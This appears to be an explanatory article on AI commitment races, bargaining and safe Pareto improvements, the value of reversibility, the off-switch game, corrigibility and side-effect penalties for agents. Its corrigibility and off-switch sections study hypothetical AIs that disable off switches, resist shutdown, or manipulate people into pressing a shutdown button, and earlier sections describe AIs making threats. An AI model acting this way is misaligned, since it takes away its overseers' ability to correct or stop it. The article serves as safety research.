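| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

CliqueBot and PrudentBot therefore defect against a player that promises to cooperate unconditionally. They cooperate only with players whose own cooperation depends on theirs.

Today's AI systems do not decide by searching for proofs, but language models can write programs that play these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models do this repeatedly and found that some wrote cooperative programs and others deceptive ones. A player needs to understand the other side's code as well as have access to it.

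### When an AI's commitments would be credible

In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä (2020) asks whether real AI systems could make such commitments in a world with several powerful AIs and no authority above them. An ideal method would work for many kinds of agreement, suit many AI designs and require fewer resources than the agreements are worth. Leskelä considers several methods and finds serious drawbacks in each.

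| Method | Why others might believe the commitment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Readable design | Others can inspect how the AI makes decisions. | Trained neural networks are opaque, and the AI may have arranged a way out before the inspection. |
| Central arbitrator | The parties jointly build a much more capable system to judge whether each is sincere. | It may cost more than the parties gain from their deals. |
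| Network of trust | An AI that two others both trust can vouch for each of them. | Such links depend on accidents of design and history. |
| Automatic device | The mechanism is simple enough for anyone to understand. | It cannot handle surprises or complicated agreements. |
| Delegate with different goals | Keeping the commitment serves the delegate's own goals. | The delegate's goals may be as hard to check as those of the AI that sent it. |
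| Reputation | An AI that breaks its word loses later deals. | It may stay honest only until the stakes are high enough. |

Leskelä thinks an AI would need to be far more capable than another to read its intentions, and points out that scientists still mostly don't understand a worm with 302 neurons. A commenter doubts this comparison because researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, whereas someone checking an AI could have all of its weights. The commenter thinks it may be easier for a large neural network to examine another one than to hide its own intentions. An AI could then commit, for instance through a blockchain, to letting one particular network decide, so others would have to check only that network.

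If being readable lets AIs make more deals, they have a reason to redesign themselves to be more readable. Leskelä therefore suggests that early AIs might be poor at making commitments, even if they surpass humans in other ways, and that their successors might be much better at it.

Most of these methods require some effort from the party that has to be convinced. Someone who expects to gain from a deal will make that effort, but the target of a threat has an incentive not to. Leskelä concludes that cooperative commitments may be easier to make credible than threats. The main exception is a simple automatic device, such as a weapon with a fixed trigger, which suits threats better than complicated trades. Refusing to make the effort also doesn't protect a target that can't avoid learning about the threat, for example because it can easily predict what the other AI will do.

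### Commitment races

An AI that can make commitments others believe may gain by committing before they do. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver must swerve or crash. In a commitment race, each party gains by committing before the others, but the parties risk making incompatible commitments.

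Kokotajlo expects races to commit first among agents that judge their options only by the consequences. These agents make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating. They also give in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse for them, even if the other side made the threat only because it expected them to give in. Concern for their reputation may restrain them when the stakes are low, but not necessarily when the stakes are very high.

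In a race to commit first, the order depends on what each party knows when it decides, not on when it acts. Suppose one AI will commit on Tuesday, and another AI predicts this on Monday and adjusts its demands. The AI that commits on Tuesday has won the race even though it acted later.

#### A game with numbers

Suppose two AIs have to divide 100. If neither commits, they settle on 50 each. If only one commits to demanding 60, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If both commit to demanding 60, neither can back down and both get nothing.

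| | The other holds back | The other commits |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | You get 50, the other gets 50 | You get 40, the other gets 60 |
| **You commit** | You get 60, the other gets 40 | Both get 0 |

Each AI should commit if it expects the other to hold back, but not if it expects the other to commit. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one for each AI taking 60 while the other accepts 40, and each AI prefers the one in which it gets 60.

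If neither knows what the other will do, there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the other AI commits. Committing is then worth

60(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 60 − 60*p*,

and holding back is worth

50(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 50 − 10*p*.

These are equal when *p* = 0.2. Each AI therefore commits 20 percent of the time, both do so 4 percent of the time, and each expects to get 48. Both would do better if they could agree to hold back, but each could then gain by breaking the agreement and taking 60.

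The worse a clash would be, the less often each AI commits. If each lost 200 when both committed, each would commit with probability 0.04 in equilibrium, and they would clash in about one game in 625. But this assumes that each correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit. If each is sure the other will give way, both will commit and clash.

#### Why early commitments are ignorant ones

An AI that waits can learn more about the other party and about bargaining in general. But it may also learn that the other party has already committed, and then the best it can get is 40. Kokotajlo argues that each agent gains by committing sooner, even though agents as a group would gain by learning more first. An AI may therefore bind itself before it knows enough to choose its commitment well.

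Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about this for a while and then modify themselves to resist and punish bullies, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Many years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

This can happen even if both use respectable definitions of fairness. Suppose a factory's AI and a hospital's AI have to divide 100 units of power, every unit they can use is worth the same to them, and the hospital can use no more than 50. Economists have proposed several ways to find a fair division:

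- The Nash bargaining solution is the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. It gives each side 50.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. The factory could have got 100 and the hospital 50, so the factory gets about 67 and the hospital about 33.

If the hospital's AI has committed to the Nash solution and the factory's AI to Kalai–Smorodinsky, the hospital's AI demands 50 and the factory's AI demands 67. Each treats the other's demand as bullying.

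One objection is that people rarely make brutal threats or fight destructive wars, so AIs might not either. Kokotajlo replies that people cannot bind themselves to lifelong revenge at will, whereas an AI may be able to do so just by changing its code. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people. He presents the whole argument as tentative and is not certain the problem is a big one.

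### Delay and the promise to back down

If each AI could verify the other's commitment instantly, the slower one would see that the other had committed, hold back from committing itself and accept 40 percent. DiGiovanni points out that a clash becomes possible when verification takes time. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent before either finds out what the other has done.

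Suppose each AI commits at a random moment within the same 10 days unless it has already verified a commitment by the other. If verification takes a day, they clash whenever the two moments fall less than a day apart, which happens 19 percent of the time. Cutting verification to an hour reduces this to less than 1 percent. But faster verification also increases the reward for committing first, because the other AI will see the commitment in time to give way. If both therefore commit at random moments within the first day, they clash about 8 percent of the time, even though verification takes only an hour.

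Each AI could instead promise to demand 60 but accept 40 if it finds that the other has also committed to 60. DiGiovanni explains that this may fail because an opponent that knows about the promise can commit to 60 without risk. The promise to back down therefore encourages the demand it was meant to deal with. An AI that foresees this may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

A compulsory waiting period has a similar weakness. If both AIs can withdraw their commitments until a deadline, each has a reason to wait for the other to withdraw first.

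### Updateless decision theory

Some researchers think a better decision theory would remove the advantage of committing first. An agent that uses updateless decision theory follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned what it now knows, rather than choosing the action that looks best given that knowledge. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, such an agent pays the driver even after reaching town.

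In the game above, an updateless agent might adopt a policy of refusing the 40. An opponent that foresees this gains nothing by committing to 60, so it doesn't commit and both get 50. Refusing slightly more than one time in six is enough, because an opponent that commits to 60 then expects slightly less than 50.

This policy deters only an opponent that foresees it. If the opponent has already committed because it expected the agent to give in, the agent still has to refuse at least some of the time, and then both get nothing. Two updateless agents can also clash if they started with different beliefs about how the other would behave.

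Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent has an incentive to do this as soon as possible, before others learn that they can exploit it. But no real agent can work out all the consequences of its policy in advance, so it has to decide how long to think before it binds itself. Updateless decision theory may therefore start the race earlier instead of ending it. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he had no way to make that resolution binding.

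### Conditional commitments

The content of a conditional commitment, such as FairBot's, depends on what others have verifiably committed to. Conditional commitments work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious alternative to mutual defection.

Bargaining is harder because there are many possible agreements. Both players could submit programs that split the 100 equally and punish any departure from that split, or programs that do the same for a split of 60 and 40. Once they have submitted matching programs, neither gains by switching, whichever split they chose, so program equilibrium does not determine which programs they should submit. If each submits a program that insists on 60, both get nothing, even though each can read the other's code.

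### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more modest remedy in 2022, called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. The agents need to agree only on making failed bargaining less harmful, not on a fair division.

DiGiovanni describes two AIs, A and B, negotiating over which values to give a more powerful successor. A demands a 50 percent share of those values. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If both keep to their demands, B destroys everything.

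Suppose A and B each replace their original program with a renegotiation program. A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80. But if their demands clash and each sees that the other is also using a renegotiation program, both propose that they each try to take over without using a doomsday device. Because the proposals match, they do this. They still fight, but the outcome is better for both than the doomsday device, and neither has reduced its demand.

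Surrogate goals, such as the worthless file that an AI comes to care about so that rivals will threaten the file instead, are another kind of safe Pareto improvement. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the next year.

#### Why agents might refuse

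An agent may worry that making conflict less damaging will encourage the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks.

The game above shows how serious this could be. Suppose the two AIs agree that if both commit, each will get 40 instead of nothing. If they commit as often as before, each now expects 49.6 instead of 48. But neither risks anything by committing any more. An AI that commits gets 60 instead of 50 if the other holds back, and 40 either way if the other commits. Both AIs will therefore commit every time and get 40, which is less than the 48 they expected without the agreement.

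DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that an agent's demands could meet to reassure the other side:

- **Participation independence:** the agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part in the improvement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

In the example, AIs that always commit could satisfy participation independence, since they demand 60 whether or not the other AI takes part. They would violate foreknowledge independence, because without the prospect of an extra 40 they would have committed only 20 percent of the time. DiGiovanni says it is still unclear whether agents need to meet the stricter condition.

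The agents might also disagree about which improvement to use, and would then have to bargain over that. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to take part and no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully accepted the others' demands. But the proof assumes that the agents commit independently, whereas in a race one of them may announce its commitment early to influence the rest. Each agent must also believe that those who refuse to take part won't bargain harder against those who do. And the agents must be able to check exactly how another's program would have responded to different commitments, which is much harder than checking what it actually did.

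Finding a safe Pareto improvement can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They give efficient methods for deciding, in some cases, whether such an improvement exists, and prove that the problem is computationally hard in others.

### How early commitments can rule out these remedies

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda focuses mainly on AIs or developers that make a safe Pareto improvement impossible before anyone has considered it. DiGiovanni calls this "lock-out" and describes two forms.

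An AI may lose the ability to use the improvement. If B has committed without exception to setting off its doomsday device if A refuses, B cannot later accept the fallback, even if both sides would prefer it. Similarly, an AI that is forbidden to change its values without human approval cannot adopt surrogate goals once no humans are left.

In other cases the AI can still use the improvement, but the parties no longer have a reason to agree to it. Surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If an AI sets its demands now and plans to adopt a surrogate goal later, it expects future threats to target something it doesn't yet care about, so it has little reason to moderate its demands. Its rivals can foresee this and may refuse to direct their threats at the surrogate goal.

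DiGiovanni wants to test whether current models recommend commitments of this kind or fail to look for alternatives. He reports that models have mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements in his group's informal experience, even with substantial background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on the first tests and says a staff shortage is holding the work back.

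Success in such tests might not carry over to more capable systems. Training models to avoid lock-out could also make them too slow to commit, since some safe Pareto improvements may work only if the agents adopt them early. DiGiovanni therefore focuses on clear mistakes in reasoning rather than on making models more cautious in general.

### Would a superintelligence solve the problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that superintelligences would avoid these races if they bargain by simulating each other, perhaps without ever communicating. Its main claim is that they are under no real time pressure, because each AI can avoid looking at the other's commitment until it has carefully chosen its own. Nobody can exploit it in the meantime, because a threat has no effect on an AI that doesn't know about it.

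The two AIs might still choose demands that overlap slightly, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the overlap. Suppose each demands 51 percent of a pie, leaving 49 percent for the other. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. Under the same rule, two AIs that demanded 60 percent would each keep 20 percent instead of nothing.

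A day after publishing the post, its writer had become less certain of this solution and gave it a 75 percent chance of working. Three days later, the writer reported what may be a fatal flaw. An AI might gain by adding an exception for opponents that committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. Giving in to them is better than a damaging fight, and the exception can't have encouraged their demand, since they didn't know about it. But if AIs make this exception, committing blindly to an extreme demand benefits an AI again, and the race to commit first resumes.

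A commenter had already given a different reason why committing to an extreme demand might not benefit an AI. If many AIs made extreme demands and hid how they had arrived at them, others would learn to suspect every unyielding opponent and refuse to give in. The post's writer thinks this may be a better argument than the original but is now less confident that the races would end fairly.

Even if a good solution exists, an AI has to find it before making a harmful commitment. Kokotajlo doubts that it will, because the pressure to commit early applies while the AI is still learning. DiGiovanni is more optimistic and expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. But he thinks skill in other areas may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of bargaining, and that an early AI or its developers could make the wrong commitment first.

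## Why the power to undo a decision has value

An AI that commits early to get ahead of its rivals may bind itself to a mistake. The safety argument against irrevocable decisions starts from this danger and has four premises:

1. The decision may be mistaken.
2. Someone may discover the mistake later.
3. Anyone who still has the power to correct the decision can then limit the loss.
4. Keeping that power costs less than it saves.

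Each premise holds for only some decisions. Economists have studied the argument since the 1970s, mostly as it applies to forests, species and the climate. AI researchers have used similar reasoning to ask whether a machine would let people switch it off.

### Option value

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how planners should treat a natural area when nobody knows how valuable it will turn out to be. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If they preserve it and few people visit, they can still log it later, but if they log it and then learn that people would have treasured it, they cannot bring it back. Logging therefore has a disadvantage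 that a comparison of average benefits leaves out, because it takes away the later choice. Claude Henry published a similar result, also in 1974, and called it the irreversibility effect.

Option value is the expected gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out in a model with two periods. Let *B*(0, *θ*) be the later benefit of a preserved forest and *B*(1, *θ*) that of a logged one, where *θ* stands for whatever nobody knows yet. If the authorities preserve the forest and learn *θ* before choosing again, they can expect

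E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}].

If they had to choose by comparing averages, they could expect only

max{E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)]}.

The option value is the first amount minus the second. It is never negative, because authorities who know *θ* can always make the choice that looked best on average, and sometimes they can make a better one. This is true even if they don't mind taking risks. But a positive option value does not always justify waiting, because by waiting the authorities give up what they would have earned by logging now.

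People seem to follow this reasoning at least roughly. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more will choose a more reversible position today. However, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the prediction can fail when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

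### A worked example

Suppose a company's AI agent can commit the company to a three-year contract for a new type of battery. The contract is worth 100 to the company if the batteries last and −60 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A laboratory test would show whether they last, but the company would lose 10 by waiting for it. Alternatively, the supplier might let the company start now and leave for a fee of 15 if the batteries don't last.

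| Choice | If the batteries last | If they don't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now, with no way out | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Wait for the test at a cost of 10 | 90 | −10 | 40 |
| Commit now, with a right to leave for 15 | 100 | −15 | 42.5 |
| Wait for the test at a cost of 35 | 65 | −35 | 15 |

A company that waits signs only if the batteries pass, so it never loses 60. If the test were free and immediate, the company could expect 50 instead of 20. The option value is therefore 30, and waiting is better than signing before the test as long as waiting costs less than 30. Suppose waiting costs 35, perhaps because the factory has no other batteries. If the supplier also will not allow withdrawal, the company does best to commit now.

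The right to leave does slightly better than the cheaper wait because the company loses no time and pays the fee only if something goes wrong. If the supplier charged the fee of 15 in advance, the company could expect only 35 and would do better to wait.

### When the premises fail

Precautions are justified only if a mistake is likely enough and serious enough. If the batteries had a 90 percent chance of lasting, committing now would be worth 84, while waiting at a cost of 10 would be worth only 80. Permanence alone does not justify precautions. Sunstein points out that every decision is irreversible in the sense that nobody can get the time back, and that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but does not call for special precautions.

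Sunstein adds that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are hard to express as a sum of money because nothing can replace what is lost. A figure like −60 can therefore obscure what someone is giving up. He doesn't claim such things are infinitely valuable, and people still make trade-offs about them.

The second premise requires that the decision-maker can learn something useful in time. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, states that delay has no benefit if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Partial knowledge may not be enough to justify waiting. If the battery test gave the right answer with probability *q*, waiting at a cost of 10 would be worth 80*q* − 40, so the test would have to be right more than 75 percent of the time for waiting to beat committing now.

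Waiting may also be the wrong way to learn. According to Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite situation, in which only an irreversible commitment produces the information, and shows that the case for caution can then disappear. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms. If the company could learn how long the batteries last only by using them for a year, it would lose 10 by waiting and learn nothing. A right to leave would still be valuable, since the company could start, learn and then withdraw.

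Some commitments prevent their maker from ever discovering a mistake. MacAskill's zealot, for example, may still be able to reverse her decision but will never see a reason to do so.

The power to correct a mistake limits the loss only if somebody uses it before the damage is done. American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989) that a court may need to stop a project while the agency completes a missing study. Officials can cancel a project once they have read the study, but they are reluctant to tear down something they have nearly finished. If the battery company would never leave, its right to leave would add nothing to the 20 it could expect without that right.

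The value of keeping the power to undo a decision varies a great deal. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. It also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake, in Iowa, in which the implied cost of deciding now, without another year to learn, was more than 75 percent of what respondents would pay on average. There are too few studies to say which result is more typical.

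### A machine that lets itself be stopped

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once someone turns it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a machine can lose this reason if it is trying to benefit a person and is unsure what she wants.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It has three choices:

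- **Act** without giving her a chance to object, which yields *U*.
- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.
- **Propose the action and wait**, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose *U* is equally likely to be 100 or −60. Acting immediately is then worth 20 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth 100 and stops it when it is worth −60, so waiting is worth 50 on average. The robot gains 30 by leaving the switch alone, which is the same as the option value of the battery contract. In both cases, the gain comes from finding out whether the action is good before it is too late, through the laboratory test for the battery contract and through the human's decision for the robot.

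The gain disappears if the robot is already certain of *U*, because it can learn nothing from her decision. A robot that is certain and also thinks she might make a mistake does better by acting without her.

An uncertain robot may bypass her too if she makes enough mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, regardless of *U*, waiting is worth 50 − 80*e*, which is more than 20 only when *e* is below 37.5 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether to stop it.

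In their own calculation, the human makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best choice, is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the robot proceed, *π*′ is how quickly that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions closely follow her interests. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it equally often but at random. The robot leaves the switch alone when Δ is positive.

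*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions about beliefs and mistakes typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's preferences as messages to the robot. It also warns that a robot has less reason to defer to an irrational human if it is too certain of what that human wants.

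Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty about what the human wants matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. The safeguard may also be temporary, because a robot that has learned almost everything about the human's wishes gains very little by waiting for her decision. If the robot has another way to learn what she wants, it might disable the off switch, find out and then decide for itself.

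### Corrigibility

The off-switch game assumes that the designers have made the robot uncertain about the right thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a machine for which this is false. Its goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would study the question. But it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

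Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such an AI must let its creators alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating them, and repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other agents. They argue that penalties for breaking these rules are not enough, because a machine that still has an incentive to resist will look for ways to do so that the rules do not cover.

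"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) describes a simple case in which programmers can press a shutdown button. The AI receives one score for its normal work and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. If it expects to score 10 from normal work and 2 from shutting down, it has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down scores 30 instead, it has a reason to get someone to press it, for example by doing something alarming.

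A method called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong developed, tries to remove both incentives by adding a correction to the shutdown score:

*f* = E[normal score | button not pressed] − E[shutdown score | button pressed].

In the example with a shutdown score of 2, the correction is 8, so the AI expects a score of 10 whether or not someone presses the button. It will shut down if someone does, and it will not give up any score just to make a press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues identify two serious problems.

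One problem is that the AI has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Suppose it writes software for heavy construction machines and could make them stop when someone presses the shutdown button. If it leaves this feature out, its shutdown score falls from 2 to −100, but the correction rises from 8 to 110, so the AI still expects a total of 10. It would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop. If the AI built a successor, the successor might not share its commitment to obey shutdown orders.

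The other problem is that the AI may arrange to have itself shut down after bad news. Suppose its normal score will be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, when the normal score is 10. The correction compensates the AI for the score it could expect with the button unpressed, so it would now expect 10 on tails as well, and building the arm would double its expected score. In a more harmful case, an AI that could not reach the button might plan to do something destructive after bad news so that people would press it.

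Soares and colleagues found no method that met all their requirements. They suspect that better reasoning about cause and effect could fix the problem with the coin, but they think the problem with successors is harder. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an AI that wants to be shut down. If such an AI escaped human control and reached its shutdown button, it would press the button instead of harming anyone. If it could not reach the button, it might manipulate people into pressing it, as Soares and colleagues had warned, but the proposal's defenders think this danger is less serious than it seems.

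### When waiting cannot be undone

Sunstein objects to a simple rule against irreversible decisions mainly because every choice may bring irreversible losses. Money spent on cutting greenhouse gas emissions is hard to recover, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But the gases accumulate while governments wait, and some stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Richard Posner, an American judge, therefore argued that early cuts buy an option to slow warming at lower cost later. Other writers have argued against early cuts because of the cost of the investments. Sunstein thinks the answer depends on the size and likelihood of the losses from acting and from waiting, and that for climate change they favour acting.

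American courts have faced the same difficulty with requests to halt logging. Stopping work usually protects a forest while the judges consider the case. But if some of the trees are diseased, closing the road loggers need to remove them could let the infection spread to other forests.

Delay can close options for AI systems too. An AI may adopt surrogate goals too late for them to work, and some deals are possible only while neither side knows which will be stronger. If humanity took a long time to reflect before making permanent choices, someone would still have to prevent irreversible events in the meantime.

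Waiting is better when it preserves more than it loses and produces information that could change the decision. When the opportunity will soon disappear, or delay would cause permanent harm, it may be better to act now and pay for a way to withdraw. If nobody offers one, an irrevocable commitment can be the safest choice, as it is for the battery company when waiting costs 35.

### Who holds the power to undo

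Someone who can reverse a bad decision can also reverse a good one. Suppose the manager who can end the battery contract would also end it for bad reasons, such as a favour to a rival supplier, in a share *m* of the cases where the batteries work. The contract with a right to leave is then worth 42.5 − 57.5*m*. If *m* is above about 39 percent, the company would do better to commit now with no right to leave.

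If the company can wait for the test at a cost of 10, a much smaller risk of misuse changes the decision. Once *m* is above about 4 percent, the company does better to wait and then sign a contract that nobody can end. After the test, it has little left to learn about the batteries, so the right to leave would mainly help a manager who wanted to misuse it.

Corrigibility raises the same problem, since an AI that accepts every correction from its developer will also accept a dishonest one. The developer could order it to break a promise to a supplier or to stop reporting the developer's misconduct. The case for leaving the developer in control is strongest when the AI's judgment is untested and other people can check the developer. It is weaker when the developer gains from the mistakes it is supposed to correct.

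The supplier and the company could limit the power to leave the contract instead of removing it, by agreeing that the company may leave only if an independent laboratory finds that the batteries have failed. The company would still be protected against bad batteries, and the manager could not end a good contract as a favour to someone else.

### Protections that work because nobody can withdraw them

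Flexibility can also make a commitment less valuable from the start. Sunstein calls the gain from giving up flexibility "precommitment value", and his examples include constitutions and threats to respond to an attack. Regulators might want to bind themselves if they expect to become short-sighted later or to give in to powerful interest groups.

In these cases, the good outcome depends on the commitment being hard to withdraw, as it did for Schelling's kidnapper and his prisoner. An AI known to back down also invites larger demands. Suppose the battery supplier will build a new production line only for a customer who cannot leave, and that without the new line the contract is worth less to the company even if the batteries last. If keeping the right to leave lowers the value of the good outcome from 100 to less than 55, the company does better to give up that right.

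An irrevocable protection is most useful when others have to rely on it, or when its maker is more likely to face temptation later than to learn something important. One example is permanently erasing a user's secrets, since she is unlikely to learn anything that would make her want them restored. A permanent rule about a new technology is much riskier, because the people who wrote it may have misunderstood the technology. Sunstein warns that a precommitment meant to prevent one environmental harm may cause another.

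Parties can sometimes get both benefits by limiting the reasons for withdrawal. The battery supplier needs to know that the company won't leave for a cheaper rival, but it can build the production line without a promise that the company will keep buying batteries that fail.

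## Reversibility as a measure and a rule for AI agents

The battery company can check its contract to see whether it may withdraw, but an AI agent that moves objects, edits files or sends payments often has no such document. Its designers therefore need another way to make it careful with actions it cannot undo. Around 2018, researchers began to build measures of reversibility into agents' goals. Companies that make language-model agents now rely more on written instructions, requests for approval and software that restores an earlier state.

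### Relative reachability

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the agent has no reason to spare a vase in its way. Designers could add a penalty for each kind of damage, but they would have to think of every kind beforehand. They could instead forbid all irreversible actions, but then the agent could never break eggs to make an omelette.

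Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract an adjustable penalty from the reward at each step:

reward − *β* · *d*(*s*; *b*).

Here *s* is the current state of the world, *b* is a baseline state, *d* measures how far the two differ, and *β* sets how much the difference counts. With a suitable *β*, the penalty outweighs the few seconds gained by walking through the vase but not the reward for making the omelette.

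The simplest choice for *d* is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But the penalty then reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead adds up everything that has become harder to reach:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*, which is lower the more steps the agent needs to get there. In the undiscounted version, the number of steps doesn't matter, and *R* is the chance that the agent can ever reach *x*.

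In one test, a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. It can push the box back from there, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it cannot restore the original arrangement exactly. The simple measure therefore gives both routes the maximum penalty.

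Suppose there are 40 possible states, and the agent could reach all of them if it left the box alone. It can still reach 30 after pushing the box to the right, but only 10 after pushing it into the corner. The undiscounted penalties are 10/40 = 0.25 and 30/40 = 0.75. If the longer route loses 2 points to extra movement and each penalty applies once, the agent takes the longer route when *β* is above 4, because the difference between the penalties, 0.5*β*, is then more than 2. In the experiment, agents with no penalty or the simple penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability nearly always took the longer route.

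### Choosing the baseline

The result also depends on what the designers compare the current state with. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds.

| Baseline | Comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. |
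| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of the belt, then puts it back so that it breaks after all. |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores any damage that would also have happened if it had done nothing at that moment. |

The stepwise baseline worked best in these tests. It penalizes the agent once for each action, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But an agent that places a vase on the belt has not broken anything yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To penalize such delayed effects, the designers have to simulate how the world would develop with and without the latest action.

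Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The crash would ruin the interior anyway, so an agent judged against doing nothing isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Following the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is hard to define such a baseline for every task.

### Attainable utility preservation

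In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) start from the possibility that designers have given an agent the wrong goal. The designers can correct the goal later, but that won't help if the agent has already destroyed what the right goal needs. For example, a factory robot that wrecks an expensive machine makes it harder to produce almost anything the factory's owners might want.

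Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions alongside its main one. It doesn't pursue these, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how much of reward *i* the agent could still collect after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designers scale the penalty and subtract it from the main reward. The extra reward functions do not have to include the right one. In the small worlds that Turner and colleagues tested, the agent avoided side effects with as few as five randomly generated functions, probably because one kind of damage usually interferes with many goals.

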